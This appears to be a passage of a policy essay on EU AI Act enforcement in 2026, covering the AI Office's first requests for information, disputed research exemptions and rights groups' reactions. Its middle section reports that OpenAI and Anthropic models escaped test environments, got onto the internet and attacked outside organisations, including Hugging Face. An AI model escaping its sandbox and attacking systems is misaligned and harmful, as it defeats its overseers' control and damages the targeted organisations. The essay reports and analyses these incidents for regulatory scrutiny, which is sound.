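- Generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that machines can read.

In the recruitment example, the rule on sensitive data could give a Californian developer a clearer legal basis for using real data to test whether its model treats applicants of different ethnic origins equally. The amendment removes an excuse for not testing, but it does not oblige anyone to look for bias, and the developer's decision under the Code remains as free as before.

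Rejecting the whole package, as the groups demanded, would also have meant rejecting the ban on sexualised images, at least in that form, and the AI Office's new powers over chatbots. The groups could reply that Parliament and Council might have passed those parts separately, without delaying the high-risk rules. The package was a bad trade for the job applicant in Antwerp, because the rights that depend on those rules now start 16 months later than planned.

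### The first use of the Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers that include restricting a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers apply to providers whether or not they have signed the code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, wrote that the Office had been very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he wrote that it now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply with each of its chapters. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their heavier duties. The Office has also set up a tool for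 whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

The first known cases concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, Virkkunen revealed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), in its account of the Euronews report, says the office sent the requests because the documents the companies had already volunteered were insufficient.

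Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. By 6 December the Commission had not opened them. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations in the EU.

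The Commission may lack a legal basis to act, because the AI Act exempts research. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Papadatos had noted in 2025 that the Code has a related gap, since it does not cover models a company uses only for its own research. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, a compulsory code would have had the same problem, because the limit is in the Act itself.

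The prediction of weak enforcement has so far proved only partly right. Four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not fined anyone or opened a formal case under the rules for models. But it sent its first requests within three weeks, demanded more when voluntary answers were inadequate, and did not exempt companies that had signed the code. Under the plan France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, an observation period without sanctions would still have been in force.

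The Commission's choice of topics fits the critics' fears better. Virkkunen said that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Monitoring use might cover sexualised images, but she did not mention discrimination or privacy. The incidents explain much of this choice, because any supervisor would ask about agents that had broken into other companies' computers. They also weaken an argument that some on the rights side had made. CDT Europe had considered loss of control too vague to test for, and Hugging Face had complained that the Code gave too much space to remote and speculative risks. About a year and a half after that complaint, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

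No digital-rights group appears to have commented publicly on the planned investigations by 6 December, although EDRi had responded to the Grok investigation within hours. The difference is understandable, since Grok's output had humiliated identifiable women and children, while the summer's victims were companies. But the outcome will still matter to the groups, because it will show how closely the AI Office is willing to examine a developer's own account of its risks.
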